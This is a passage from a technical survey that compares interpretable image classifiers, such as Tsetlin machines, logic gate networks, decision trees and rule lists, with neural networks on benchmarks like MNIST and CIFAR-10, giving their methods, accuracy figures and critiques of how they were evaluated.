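where clip means that any v above T counts as T, and any v below −T counts as −T. If T = 15 and the vote sum is 6, the probability is (15 − 6) / 30 = 0.3. At a vote sum of −15 it would be 1, and at 15 it would be 0. For the wrong class the minus sign becomes a plus, so the same vote sum of 6 would give 0.7.

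T keeps the clauses from all learning the same common pattern. Once enough clauses vote for ordinary sevens, those images no longer cause feedback, and the remaining clauses can adapt to rarer forms, such as sevens with a crossbar.

### Noisy XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It makes a good test because neither input reveals anything about the answer on its own. Granmo generated 10,000 examples with twelve true-or-false inputs, of which only two determined the answer, and then inverted 40% of the answers. The machine had 20 clauses, with T = 15 and s = 3.9, and trained on half of the examples. Four of the clauses it learned were:

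| Vote | Clause |
|---|---|
| for | NOT x1 AND x2 |
| for | x1 AND NOT x2 |
| against | NOT x1 AND NOT x2 |
| against | x1 AND x2 |

This is the exact rule, without any of the ten irrelevant inputs.

Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026), in *torchtsetlin*, repeated the test in November with six software libraries for Tsetlin machines, including their own. Five scored 100% on correctly labelled test examples, and their own library printed the rule in the form "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1". The sixth, which starts its counters differently and shares its clauses between classes, scored 54.94%, barely better than guessing.

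An analysis by Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, helps explain why the noise does so little harm. The vote sum for an input settles where the upward and downward feedback balance, at

v = T × (2P − 1)

where P is the share of such inputs that carry the label "true". If 40% of the labels are wrong, an input for which XOR is true still has that label 60% of the time. Its vote sum therefore settles near 15 × (1.2 − 1) = 3, which is small but positive, so the machine answers correctly.

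Like the 4 by 4 images in the previous section, noisy XOR comes from a short logical rule, so success on it is little evidence that a method will work on photographs.

### The convolutional version

An ordinary clause refers to fixed pixels, so it misses a stroke that has moved a little to the left. Granmo and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by applying each clause to small patches of the image. With a 10 by 10 window, a 28 by 28 image has 19 × 19 = 361 overlapping patches. The program tests the clause on every patch, and the clause casts a single vote if one or more of them match.

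Clauses can also contain literals about the patch's position. One published clause for the digit zero matches only in the upper left of the image, and others match in the remaining three corners, so together they trace the digit's outline.

Training hardly changes, except that if several patches match a clause, the program picks one at random and gives the clause feedback as if that patch were the whole image. Over many images, this spreads the clauses across different parts of the object.

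A convolutional Tsetlin machine uses shared filters, as a CNN does, but has only one layer. A CNN's later layers can combine an edge and a curve into a wheel, and then wheels and windows into a car, whereas the Tsetlin machine can only add up the votes of its separate clauses.

The 2019 version also gives each clause a weight, which starts at 1. When a clause fires, Type I feedback raises its weight by 1 and Type II feedback lowers it by 1, but never below 1. The last step is therefore a weighted sum, as in the readout of the algebraic method, but its weights are whole numbers that never change sign.

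### Accuracy on digits and clothes

The ordinary machine scored 98.57% on MNIST and 90.09% on Fashion-MNIST in the 2019 comparison. This is about level with the best of the 360 MLPs in the previous section, which had 10,000 fewer training images. The convolutional machine did better:

| | Clauses per class | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best epoch | 8,000 | 99.40% | 91.50% |
| 2019, mean of last 100 epochs | 8,000 | 99.33% | 91.18% |
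| 2019, mean of last 100 epochs | 2,000 | 99.22% | 89.89% |
| 2026 re-runs, final epoch | 2,000 | 99.11% | 90.06% |
| Simple CNN | | 99.06% | 90.7% |
| 18-layer CNN (PreActResNet-18) | | 99.56% | 92.00% |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. In their summary, Granmo and colleagues report the accuracies from the best epoch, 99.4% and 91.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because identifying the best epoch requires looking at the test results.

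Thambawita and colleagues avoided this in their re-runs. They fixed the rules of the comparison in advance, took all settings from earlier publications, and measured accuracy after the last of 30 epochs, averaged over five runs. Their results are lower than the 2019 peaks, mostly because their machines had a quarter as many clauses. Compared with 2019 machines of the same size, the re-runs were 0.11 points lower on MNIST and 0.17 points higher on Fashion-MNIST. The original results therefore seem sound, although the method's inventor took part in both studies.

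The re-runs included no neural networks, so the accuracy gap still depends on the 2019 comparison, for which Granmo and colleagues copied the CNN scores from other papers. Averaged over the last 100 epochs, the large convolutional machine's accuracy was 0.27 percentage points above the simple CNN's on MNIST and 0.48 points above it on Fashion-MNIST, but 0.23 and 0.82 points below the 18-layer network's. The researchers considered simple CNNs the fair baseline for a single-layer method, and acknowledged that these datasets are "rather simple to solve for deep CNNs".

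Training by reward and penalty can also make a machine less accurate, which the averages don't show. Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* that on two text datasets and one of faces, accuracy peaked within a few epochs and then fell on both the training and test examples. This contrasts with Granmo's 2018 argument, supported by a sketch of a proof, that the machine finds the most accurate formula with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

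Their remedy replaces T with a loss function, the kind of explicit error measure that neural networks minimise. For each clause k, the program flips the clause's output, from firing to not firing or the reverse, and calculates how much the loss changes. It then gives the clause feedback with probability

1 − e^(−λ|ΔL_k|)

where ΔL_k is the change in the loss and λ sets how strongly the machine reacts. The literals still have their counters, but the clause weights are now ordinary decimal numbers that follow the gradient of the loss, as a neural network's weights do. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised final accuracy from 90.32% to 90.49%, and on MNIST it changed accuracy from 98.75% to 98.55%. The larger benefit was in how well the machine's stated confidence matched its accuracy. With cross entropy, the standard loss for classification, the mismatch shrank by a factor of 3 to 11 on the six datasets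 in the study.

### CIFAR-10

Tsetlin machines have become much more accurate on colour photographs, mostly because researchers gave them better inputs and more clauses. *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* (Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo, 2024) reports a record accuracy of 82.8%, up from 60.7% in a 2020 master's thesis and 75.1% in 2023.

Two methods reached 75.1% in 2023. One, called Drop Clause, used 60,000 clauses and ignored a random selection of them during training to reduce overfitting. The other was the composite, a team of machines that Granmo (2023), in *TMComposites*, trained separately on different Boolean versions of the same images. There were four of these specialists:

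- One compared each pixel with the average brightness around it, which brings out larger shapes (57.0% alone).
- Two compared each colour value with eight fixed thresholds, which preserves colour and texture (62.1% and 62.7%).
- One used a histogram of gradients, a summary of the directions in which brightness changes in each part of the image (63.5%).

To combine them, the program first divides each machine's vote sums by the difference between its largest and smallest vote sum over all images and classes, because one machine may have far more votes than another. It then adds the results for each class:

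score(class) = v₁(class)/α₁ + v₂(class)/α₂ + … + v_r(class)/α_r

Here v₁ is the first machine's vote sum, α₁ is its divisor, and r is the number of machines. The combined system predicts the class with the highest score. A machine with a large vote sum for one class has more influence than a machine with small sums for all of them. Combining the machines works because the specialists make different mistakes. The four together scored 75.1%, almost 12 points more than the best one alone. On Fashion-MNIST, the same approach reached 93.0%, a point above the 18-layer CNN in the 2019 comparison.

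Grønningsæter and colleagues increased the number of specialised machines to 22. They used seven kinds of Booleanisation, including two standard methods for finding edges and separating objects from their background, and trained half of the machines on mirrored copies of the images as well as the originals.

| Clauses per specialist | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
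| Best single specialist | 65.4% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 71.7% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| All 22 together | 79.5% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 82.2% | 82.7% | 82.8% |

Raising the number of clauses 32-fold added 10 points to the best single machine but only 3.3 to the team, and the last doubling added 0.1. Larger machines alone are therefore unlikely to close the remaining gap. Grønningsæter and colleagues compare their result with that of a Vision Transformer, a neural network with 632 million weights that scores above 99% on CIFAR-10, and say that interpretable methods "fall short".

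The 82.8% figure may also be slightly too high. The researchers chose the settings by running 50 short trials for each type of specialist and keeping the most accurate combination, but they mention no validation set. More importantly, the learning method accounts for only part of the accuracy. The composite relies on edge detectors and gradient histograms that engineers designed over decades, whereas a CNN learns its own filters from the pixels. This needn't make the composite less useful in practice.

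The composite has at least 22 × 64,000 clauses, or 1.4 million, which is probably too many for anyone to read. A smaller machine better shows what the method achieves by itself. In 2025, Helin and colleagues trained one convolutional machine with 2,000 clauses per class and at most about 64 literals per clause. It reached 65% after eight hours on one graphics processor, about 10 points above the best MLP in the previous section and about 18 points below the composite.

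A user can at least tell from the vote sums which of this machine's answers deserve more trust. Helin and colleagues converted the sums into a score between 0 and 1, which is high when one class has strong support and the others have little. On the 1,231 test images with a score of 0.6 or more, the machine was right 93.2% of the time. A user could accept those answers and have a person check the rest, but that person would have to check almost 88% of the images.

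No later Tsetlin machine appears to have beaten 82.8% on CIFAR-10, which Helin and colleagues still called the best result in July 2025. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, introduced a version with several layers of clauses, which can refer to the results of other clauses. It scored 3.86 points higher on CIFAR-10 than a convolutional machine. The same gain over the best single machine would give only 79.3%. The two studies from November 2026 did not test CIFAR-10.

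A Tsetlin machine needs little more than logic operations and counting, so some engineers care more about efficiency than record accuracy. *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip for simpler images and plans for a second chip that would run four specialist Tsetlin machines on CIFAR-10. It would classify about 3,440 images per second, with an estimated accuracy of 79%.

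### Faces

The strongest evidence that a Tsetlin machine can compete with a deep CNN on larger colour images comes from CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled for 40 attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing hat". Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) compared a machine of 25,000 clauses with ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, in *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*. They shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and used eight brightness thresholds for each colour.

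| | Tsetlin machine | ResNet50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.50% | 88.82% | 2.32 points |
| F1 | 86.56% | 88.07% | 1.51 points |

These gaps are small for a one-layer model, but the comparison favoured the Tsetlin machine in two ways. The researchers tuned their machine's settings but don't describe tuning ResNet50's. They also used only seven of the 40 attributes, each present in a similar share of the images, because they found Tsetlin machines "highly sensitive to class imbalance". Many high-stakes tasks are imbalanced. In a screening programme, for example, most patients don't have the disease.

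The loss-guided study a year later included all 40 attributes. With 80,000 clauses and the standard feedback rule, the machine reached a macro-F1 of 55.2%. A loss function designed for rare labels raised this to 63.9%. For "bald", which applies to 2.3% of the images, F1 rose from 30.0% to 57.4%.

Shende and colleagues also combined the clauses for each attribute into a picture of the pixels that mattered most. Under the standard rule, the picture for "wearing necktie" highlighted the face instead of the area where a tie would be. Under premise 1 of the substitution argument, people should be able to find this kind of fault in a transparent model. The study had no neural network baseline, so it provides no accuracy gap for the full set of attributes.

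## Networks of logic gates trained by gradient descent

A logic gate network classifies images with the same AND, OR and XOR gates that make up computer chips. It learns by gradient descent, the small, error-reducing adjustments that train neural networks, rather than by reward and penalty as Tsetlin machines do. The best of these networks scores 86.29% on CIFAR-10, which is 3.5 points above the best combination of Tsetlin machines but more than 12 points below the strongest neural networks. Most researchers in this area want fast hardware that uses little energy, and few claim that people can read the resulting networks.

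### Choosing among 16 gates

A gate has two inputs, each 0 or 1, so there are four possible input pairs. It outputs 0 or 1 for each pair, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. Some are trivial, such as the gate that always outputs 0 and the gate that outputs its first input.

In the original method, each gate takes its inputs from two randomly chosen outputs of the previous layer, and these connections never change. Training only selects each gate's type from the 16 options, and the finished circuit has no weights.

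Gradient descent needs small changes, but swapping AND for OR is a jump. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, solved this in two steps. They first let every signal take any value between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the signal is 1. Each gate then outputs the probability that its answer is 1, assuming that its inputs are independent. Here are five of the 16 gates, with inputs a and b:

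| Gate | Answers to 00, 01, 10, 11 | Real-valued version | Output for a = 0.8, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ab | 0.4 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | a + b − ab | 0.9 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | a + b − 2ab | 0.5 |
| Pass on a | 0, 0, 1, 1 | a | 0.8 |
| NOT AND | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 − ab | 0.6 |

They then made each unit a blend of all 16 gates during training. A unit has 16 parameters w, and a formula called softmax turns them into shares p that add up to 1:

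p_i = e^(w_i) / (e^(w_1) + e^(w_2) + … + e^(w_16))

output = p_1 f_1(a, b) + p_2 f_2(a, b) + … + p_16 f_16(a, b)

Here f_i is the real-valued version of gate i. For example, suppose that a unit with inputs 0.8 and 0.5 has a share of 0.75 on AND, 0.25 on OR and practically nothing on the other gates. Its output is

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.525

A small change in w_i changes the output at the rate p_i × (f_i − output). This rate is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.525), or about 0.09, for OR and about −0.09 for AND. So if a higher output would reduce the network's error, gradient descent raises OR's parameter and lowers AND's.

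### What the switch to single gates costs

After training, the program keeps only the gate with the largest share in each unit. The unit in the example becomes an AND gate, and its output for the same inputs drops from 0.525 to 0.4. Later layers were trained with the blended value, so many such shifts together can change the predicted class.

The finished circuit also uses only zeros and ones, so the inputs can't stay at 0.8 and 0.5. If they become 1 and 0, the AND gate outputs 0 instead of 0.4. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) follows earlier work by Kim in separating these two effects. The selection gap comes from replacing the blend of gates with one gate, and the computation gap comes from running that gate on zeros and ones.

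Replacing each unit's mix of gates with a single gate loses little accuracy if the unit already gives that gate nearly all its weight. Petersen and colleagues found that most units reach this state, and that the replacement lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1 percentage points. The accuracies they report are for finished circuits and so include this loss.

The largest share can also belong to the wrong gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit with 0.4 on "pass on a", 0.3 on "pass on b" and 0.3 on OR. For the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. This is closest to OR, but the standard rule selects "pass on a". The paper instead gives each unit four parameters rather than 16, one for each input pair, and rounds each output to 0 or 1 after training. In the example, this gives 0, 1, 1 and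 1, which is OR. The problem grows with depth. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, a network five times the usual depth was more than 1.3 times as accurate with this method as without it.

Gerlach proves that even when a blended network is the best possible and every unit's largest share is arbitrarily close to 1, it can turn into a circuit that is worse than the best circuit by a fixed amount. The proof requires ever larger networks, presumably because many tiny remainders add up. In Gerlach's tests on CIFAR-10, how evenly a unit's shares were spread across gates hardly predicted how the error would change when the program fixed its gate. Gerlach therefore proposes fixing gates gradually during training, each one when the gradients predict that this will reduce the error. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, instead fix the convolutional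 layers in order, starting with the first, so that later layers can adapt to inputs of 0 and 1.

### Choosing a class by counting

The last layer has many outputs for each class. With 1,000 outputs and ten classes, each class has a group of 100. The program counts the 1s in each group and predicts the class with the highest count. Every output has the same influence, as in the simplest Tsetlin machine.

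During training, the program divides these counts by a constant called the temperature before it calculates the error. A low temperature exaggerates small differences between classes, and a high one smooths them out. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same network scored 37.82% on CIFAR-10 with a temperature of 1 and 54.72% with a temperature of 100. Users therefore need validation data to choose the temperature, a step that algebraic machine learning avoids because its settings are fixed.

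Brändle and colleagues also replaced the count with ordinary neural layers that have learned weights, which lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.88% to between 41% and 44%. The algebraic method, by contrast, gained five points on the same dataset from its weighted readout. Logic gate networks don't depend on such a readout, so their accuracy comes from the circuit itself.

### Gate trees and OR pooling

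The 2022 networks reached 98.47% on MNIST with 384,000 gates, about the same as a large MLP. On CIFAR-10, the smallest network had 48,000 gates and scored 51.27% using coarse colour values. An MLP with 12.6 million weights scored 50.79% on the same inputs. The largest logic gate network, with 5.12 million gates and finer colour values, scored 62.14%. An MLP that received the full colour values and was trained to imitate a CNN scored 74.3%.

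Random connections across the whole image were a serious handicap, because neighbouring pixels rarely met in the same gate. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, addressed this with small trees of gates that each look at one patch of the image. A tree with two levels has three gates and four inputs:

f_3( f_1(a_1, a_2), f_2(a_3, a_4) )

A kernel in these networks is a tree of logic gates. In the CIFAR-10 networks, each kernel has seven gates in three levels and takes eight inputs from a 3-by-3-pixel patch. As in a CNN, the network applies the same kernel at every position.

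OR pooling follows each layer of kernels. It divides each kernel's results into 2 by 2 blocks and replaces each block with a 1 if any of its four results is 1, and a 0 otherwise. This records that a pattern is present but not exactly where, and it halves the height and width. Four rounds reduce a 32 by 32 image to 2 by 2, and randomly connected layers and the final count then classify the image. Later kernels can combine patterns that earlier ones found, which the one-layer convolutional Tsetlin machine can't do.

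Deep networks of logic gates are hard to train from a random start. Every gate has an opposite, such as AND and NOT AND, and a small change in an input moves their outputs in opposite directions. If a unit gives both gates similar shares, these effects nearly cancel, and hardly any information about the error reaches the early layers. Petersen and colleagues therefore start every unit with a share of about 90% for the gate "pass on a". Signals then travel through the network almost unchanged until training finds better gates.

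Removing any one of the main ideas from a network that scored 84.99% lowered its accuracy. The network scored 76.18% with the old random initialization, 81.45% without OR pooling, and 80.98% when each kernel was a single gate instead of a tree.

| Version | Gates | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, random connections | 48,000 | 51.27% |
| 2022 | 512,000 | 57.39% |
| 2022 | 1.28 million | 60.78% |
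| 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| 2024, convolutional | 400,000 | 60.38% |
| 2024 | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| 2024 | 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| 2024 | 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| 2024 | 61.0 million | 86.29% |

With 400,000 gates, the convolutional design did about as well as the 2022 design with 1.28 million. But the jump in accuracy from 71% to 80% has more than one cause, because the three largest networks also received finer colour information and the output of hand-designed edge and curvature detectors. The best Tsetlin machines rely on similar extra inputs.

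Petersen and colleagues compared these networks mainly with neural networks already simplified to run fast, for example by restricting every weight to +1 or −1. One of these scored 86.28% and would need 1.78 billion gates, 29 times as many as the gate network. Such simplified networks give up accuracy for speed, so matching one is weak evidence about the gap between gate networks and the best CNNs. On MNIST, the largest convolutional gate network scored 99.35%, about 0.2 points below the 18-layer CNN in the Tsetlin comparison.

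### Newer networks are smaller, not more accurate

The 86.29% accuracy from 2024 still seems to be the record for logic gate networks on CIFAR-10. Later studies have mostly tried to reach a given accuracy with fewer gates, especially by learning the connections as well as the gates.

In Wang and colleagues' method, each unit blends 16 candidates, each with its own gate and pair of inputs. Once one candidate's share reaches 95%, the program replaces the other 15 with new random ones to continue the search for a better one. Together with simpler kernels, this gave 72.09% accuracy with 2.33 million gates, compared with 71.37% for a network of the 2024 design with 7 million. Their results for the two smallest 2024 designs are close to the original ones, which makes the original figures more credible at those sizes.

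The savings are larger for small networks. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports that learned connections raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an 8,000-gate network from 44.08% to 52.27%, slightly above the 2022 network with six times as many gates. According to *A Method for Optimizing Connections in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), 16,000 gates are enough for 98.68% on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, 8,000 gates with learned connections scored 87.16%, the same as 48,000 with fixed ones.

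Gate networks are weaker than MLPs on Fashion-MNIST. Brändle and colleagues trained both on the greyscale images and tested them on versions with only black and white pixels, where the basic gate network scored 78.35% and the best MLP 78.90%. But MLPs don't need black and white images, and the MLP scored 89.01% on greyscale ones. The convolutional gate network scored 87.41%, 1.6 points lower. More brightness thresholds would probably narrow this gap.

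### Limits to growth

Brändle and colleagues ran the hardest test of the basic design, using ImageNet-32, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They compared gate networks with six layers of 256,000 gates to an MLP with three layers of 512 neurons, and gave both the same Boolean inputs. With a suitable temperature, the gate network came close to the MLP on up to 100 classes. With more classes, the MLP was better at every temperature they tried, and doubling the gates per layer did not help significantly.

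Brändle and colleagues suspect that the gate networks do worse than the MLP on photographs because each output depends on too little of the image. A gate has two inputs, each of which comes from a gate with two inputs, and so on. After six layers, an output can depend on at most 2⁶ = 64 of the 9,216 input values, or 0.7%, whereas every neuron in an MLP's first layer receives all of them. The final count is probably not the cause, since the gate networks beat the same MLP on artificial data with up to 2,000 classes, where each class had its own fixed pattern of bits.

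More layers would let each output draw on more of the image, but accuracy can collapse in deeper networks. Rüttgers and colleagues prevented this collapse, yet found that extra depth brought little benefit. They also found that finer brightness thresholds helped an ordinary CNN but not a convolutional gate network, and suspect that randomly connected gates can't use the extra detail.

In October 2026, Park, Lee and colleagues reported in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* that widening the network by adding kernels to each layer eventually stopped improving accuracy on CIFAR-10. To find out why, they compared the kernels in each layer gate by gate and counted the input pairs on which the gates' outputs differed. Each gate has four possible input pairs, so two kernels with seven gates each can differ on up to 28. The average difference was only 3.05 with 128 kernels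 in the first layer and fell to 1.86 with 512, so the wider networks were filling up with near-duplicate kernels.

Their remedy is to divide the kernels into groups and use only one group for each image. A small circuit of gates, the router, takes the image as input and outputs a few bits for each group, and the group with the most 1s is used. In their preferred version, the groups share all but the first level of each tree, where the duplication was worst. With 576 kernels in the first layer, this raised accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28%. A router with random, untrained gates reached 69.35%, so nearly half of the gain came from having groups at all.

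Duplication may not be a general limit, for two reasons. First, the measure compares gates but ignores their connections, and two kernels with identical gates can detect different things if they take different pixels as input. Second, the ordinary network in this study was much less accurate than the 2024 network of similar width, which scored 80.17% with the help of its edge detectors. Doubling the 2024 network's width raised its accuracy to 84.99%, but doubling it again added only 1.3 points, so returns do eventually diminish. Park and colleagues say that logic gate networks "still lag behind mature architectures such as CNNs and Transformers" in accuracy.

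### Speed first, with interpretability claims for tables

Researchers accept these limits because the circuits are extremely fast. A 2022 network classified more than a million MNIST images per second on one processor core. On a programmable chip, the 2024 network with 16 million gates classifies a CIFAR-10 image in 24 nanoseconds, and a network by Wang and colleagues classifies an MNIST digit in 6.48 nanoseconds, with 99.38% accuracy. The networks are intended for phones, sensors and other small devices with limited power. None of these researchers argues for image networks on the grounds that people can read them, and whether anyone could read a circuit of 61 million gates is a separate question.

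The clearest claims of interpretability come from Princeton University and concern tables of named measurements rather than images. In 2024, Chang Yue and Niraj Jha introduced a logic gate network that learns its gates, connections and input thresholds together, which makes the finished circuits very small. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) tested it on 20 tabular datasets, most of them medical or financial. They call the circuits interpretable and trace one decision in full.

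The example is a circuit for diagnosing hepatitis C that uses four of the twelve available measurements and about 22 operations. For one patient, the circuit produced 8 votes for "disease" and 7 for "healthy". Suh and Jha trace the active connections back from "disease" and find three conditions: the level of the enzyme ALP is above 40.62, AST is at most 55.09 and GGT is at most 36.22. A doctor might well question the AST condition, since hepatitis usually raises AST. This supports premise 1 of the substitution argument, because the doctor can see the condition and object to it. But the explanation leaves out the seven votes for "healthy", which nearly changed the diagnosis.

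These small circuits are often much less accurate than neural networks. Suh and Jha compared the circuits' balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, with that of MLPs. The gap was 6.7 points on hepatitis C, 24 on a table of measurements of printed letters and 27 on a dataset named PDAC. To narrow it, they trained circuits to match an MLP's probabilities as well as the correct labels, a technique called distillation. The best of four variants reduced the gap on hepatitis C to 2.2 points, but the gap on the letters was still more than 21. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of distillation, because picking the best variant for each dataset requires looking at the test results.

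## Decision trees, short rule lists and hybrids with neural features

Tsetlin machines and logic gate networks need thousands or millions of parts to be accurate. Decision trees and short rule lists are much smaller but about 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate than a good MLP on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Hybrids use a neural network to turn pixels into features, so only the final decision is readable. The best hybrids come within a fraction of a percentage point of an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but people can't read the part that produces the features.

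### Single trees and random forests

A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels, such as "is pixel 350 darker than 128?" Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the class. The training algorithm picks the question that best separates the classes, splits the images accordingly, and repeats this within each group. Classifying an image with a tree of depth 10 takes at most ten questions, so a single decision is easy to follow, though the whole tree can have up to 1,024 leaves.

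Xiao and colleagues tested standard methods on Fashion-MNIST when they introduced it. Their best single trees scored 79.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 88.6% on MNIST. A random forest, which combined the votes of 100 trees each trained on a different random sample of the data, scored 87.3% and about 97%. An MLP with one layer of 100 neurons did about as well. But a person would have to trace 100 paths to follow one of the forest's decisions.

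In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) also tested trees on CIFAR-10. A single tree scored 30.46% and a random forest 43.03%. XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, reached 55.41%, slightly above the best MLP in the algebraic comparison. Bertsimas and colleagues call ordinary single trees fully interpretable, but not forests or XGBoost. Combining trees in XGBoost therefore added 25 points over a single tree, but it also made the model unreadable.

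### Rules learned from groups of similar images

Nössig, Hell and Moser (2022) learn short rules in three steps. First, a standard technique compresses each image, for example to 50 numbers for MNIST. Next, a clustering program uses these numbers to sort the images of each class into up to five groups. With three groups, the zeros separated into straight, round and slanted ones. Finally, a rule learner produces at most 20 rules for each group from the original pixels, converted to black and white.

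One rule for zero has eight conditions: pixels 215, 386 and 443 must be black, and pixels 325, 382, 462, 466 and 719 must be white. If the pixels are numbered row by row, the three black ones lie on the right side of the ring, and four of the white ones lie in the hole.

If rules for several classes match an image, the program chooses the class with the longest matching rule. If no rule matches, it chooses the class whose rules come closest to matching, so the answer is only a best fit, as with counting misses in the algebraic method.

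Nössig and colleagues tried three rule learners. FOIL, one of the oldest, did best, with 94.3% accuracy on MNIST and 84.6% on Fashion-MNIST. RIPPER scored 91.6% and 83.3%, and IREP scored 88.6% and 79.9%. The clustering mostly saved time, since FOIL was just as accurate without it but took 33 minutes on MNIST instead of five.

Several newer systems for learning logic programs couldn't handle images as large as MNIST's, which have 784 pixels. Nössig and colleagues tested them on a toy problem whose answer was the rule "the first and last pixels are black". ILASP found the rule only for images of up to five pixels, and Popper only for images of fewer than 100.

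FOIL scores four to five points below the best MLP on both datasets. Its rule list is also longer than the single example suggests, since five groups of 20 rules allow 100 rules per class and 1,000 in total.

The method's practical test used dental bills from a German health insurer, which needs to know the type of service on each line to decide how much to refund. Neural networks and boosted trees reached 91% accuracy using the cost, the date and similar information, while RIPPER reached 86%. An insurance clerk understands these inputs, so the rules are probably easier to check than rules about pixels, but the accuracy gap is as large as on Fashion-MNIST.

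### Taxonomic networks

A taxonomic network sorts images into a tree of concepts, from general ones near the top to specific ones further down. In *Taxonomic Networks*, Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) trained such trees with a symbolic procedure and with a neural one.

The symbolic procedure is a version of Cobweb, a method from 1987. Each concept stores the average brightness of every pixel over its images, along with the variance. The average forms a blurry picture, or prototype, that people can look at. Training images arrive one at a time and move down the tree. At each branch, the program can add the image to an existing concept, create a new concept, merge two concepts, or split one up. It chooses the operation that gives the highest value of

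p(c₁) × D(c₁, parent) + p(c₂) × D(c₂, parent) + …

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the concepts below the parent, p is the share of the parent's images in each concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is higher for large groups that differ clearly from the parent's average.

To teach the program the classes, Wang and colleagues wrote each training image's label into its first ten pixels. For a test image, the program searches for the best-matching concepts and uses them to predict those ten pixels.

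In the neural procedure, the tree has a fixed shape, and each branching point calculates a weighted sum of the pixels to send the image left or right. Gradient descent adjusts the weights. A formula can convert a two-way branch of a symbolic tree into a neural one. The weight for each pixel is

w = (average on the left − average on the right) / variance in the parent

so a pixel matters most if its brightness differs clearly between the two groups. The reverse conversion has no unique answer, because many pairs of prototypes give the same dividing line. The program picks the pair closest to the averages of the images on each side.

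| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic procedure | 96.42% | 84.04% | 33.73% |
| Neural procedure | 96.29% | 86.72% | 37.95% |

The symbolic procedure leads by only 13 images in 10,000 on MNIST, and both procedures are about two points below the best MLP. On CIFAR-10 they are at least 16 points below it. Since both produce the same kind of tree, the differences between them mainly reflect how well each procedure searches for a good tree. The symbolic procedure was more accurate with small amounts of data on all three datasets. On MNIST it took 86 seconds on one processor core, while the neural procedure took 133 seconds on a graphics card.

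### Trees with a small network at every branch

Bertsimas and colleagues made single trees more accurate by replacing the one-pixel test at each branching point with a calculation on the whole image. Their trees are also "soft", which means that each branching point calculates a number f and sends the image right with weight σ(f) and left with weight 1 − σ(f), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The image reaches every leaf with some weight, and the final answer is the weighted average over the leaves. Each branching point calculates f as a weighted sum of pixels in the simpler version and with its own small one-layer CNN in the convolutional version.

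| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary tree | 86.00% | 79.97% | 30.46% |
| Random forest | 94.18% | 84.42% | 43.03% |
| XGBoost | 97.74% | 90.81% | 55.41% |
| Soft tree, weighted sums | 98.61% | 90.55% | 53.29% |
| Soft tree, convolutional | 98.87% | 92.21% | 68.64% |

The random forests in this comparison were about three percentage points less accurate than those of Xiao and colleagues on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the soft trees' lead over forests.

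An image is hard to follow through a tree when its weight is spread over hundreds of leaves. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore added a penalty that concentrates each image's weight on fewer leaves. In a CIFAR-10 tree with 16 leaves, the penalty raised the share of images with at least half their weight on five leaves from 10% to 85%, and raised accuracy from 58.62% to 60.58%. With 256 leaves, it lowered accuracy from 67.54% to 66.14%, and it still took 50 leaves to account for half the weight of most images.

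They conclude that even their most complex trees are considerably more interpretable than deep neural networks. Part of their evidence is a set of pictures showing branching points in a tree that distinguishes men from women in photographs. Some of these branching points focus on the eyes and others on the nose and mouth. But the researchers chose these six of the tree's 31 branching points because their patterns looked meaningful.

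### Prototypes inside a neural network

Nössig and colleagues considered learning rules from a CNN's features instead of pixels. They expected the rules to be nearly as accurate as the CNN but rejected the idea because the rules would refer to features that nobody understands. Hybrids accept this limitation or try to reduce it.

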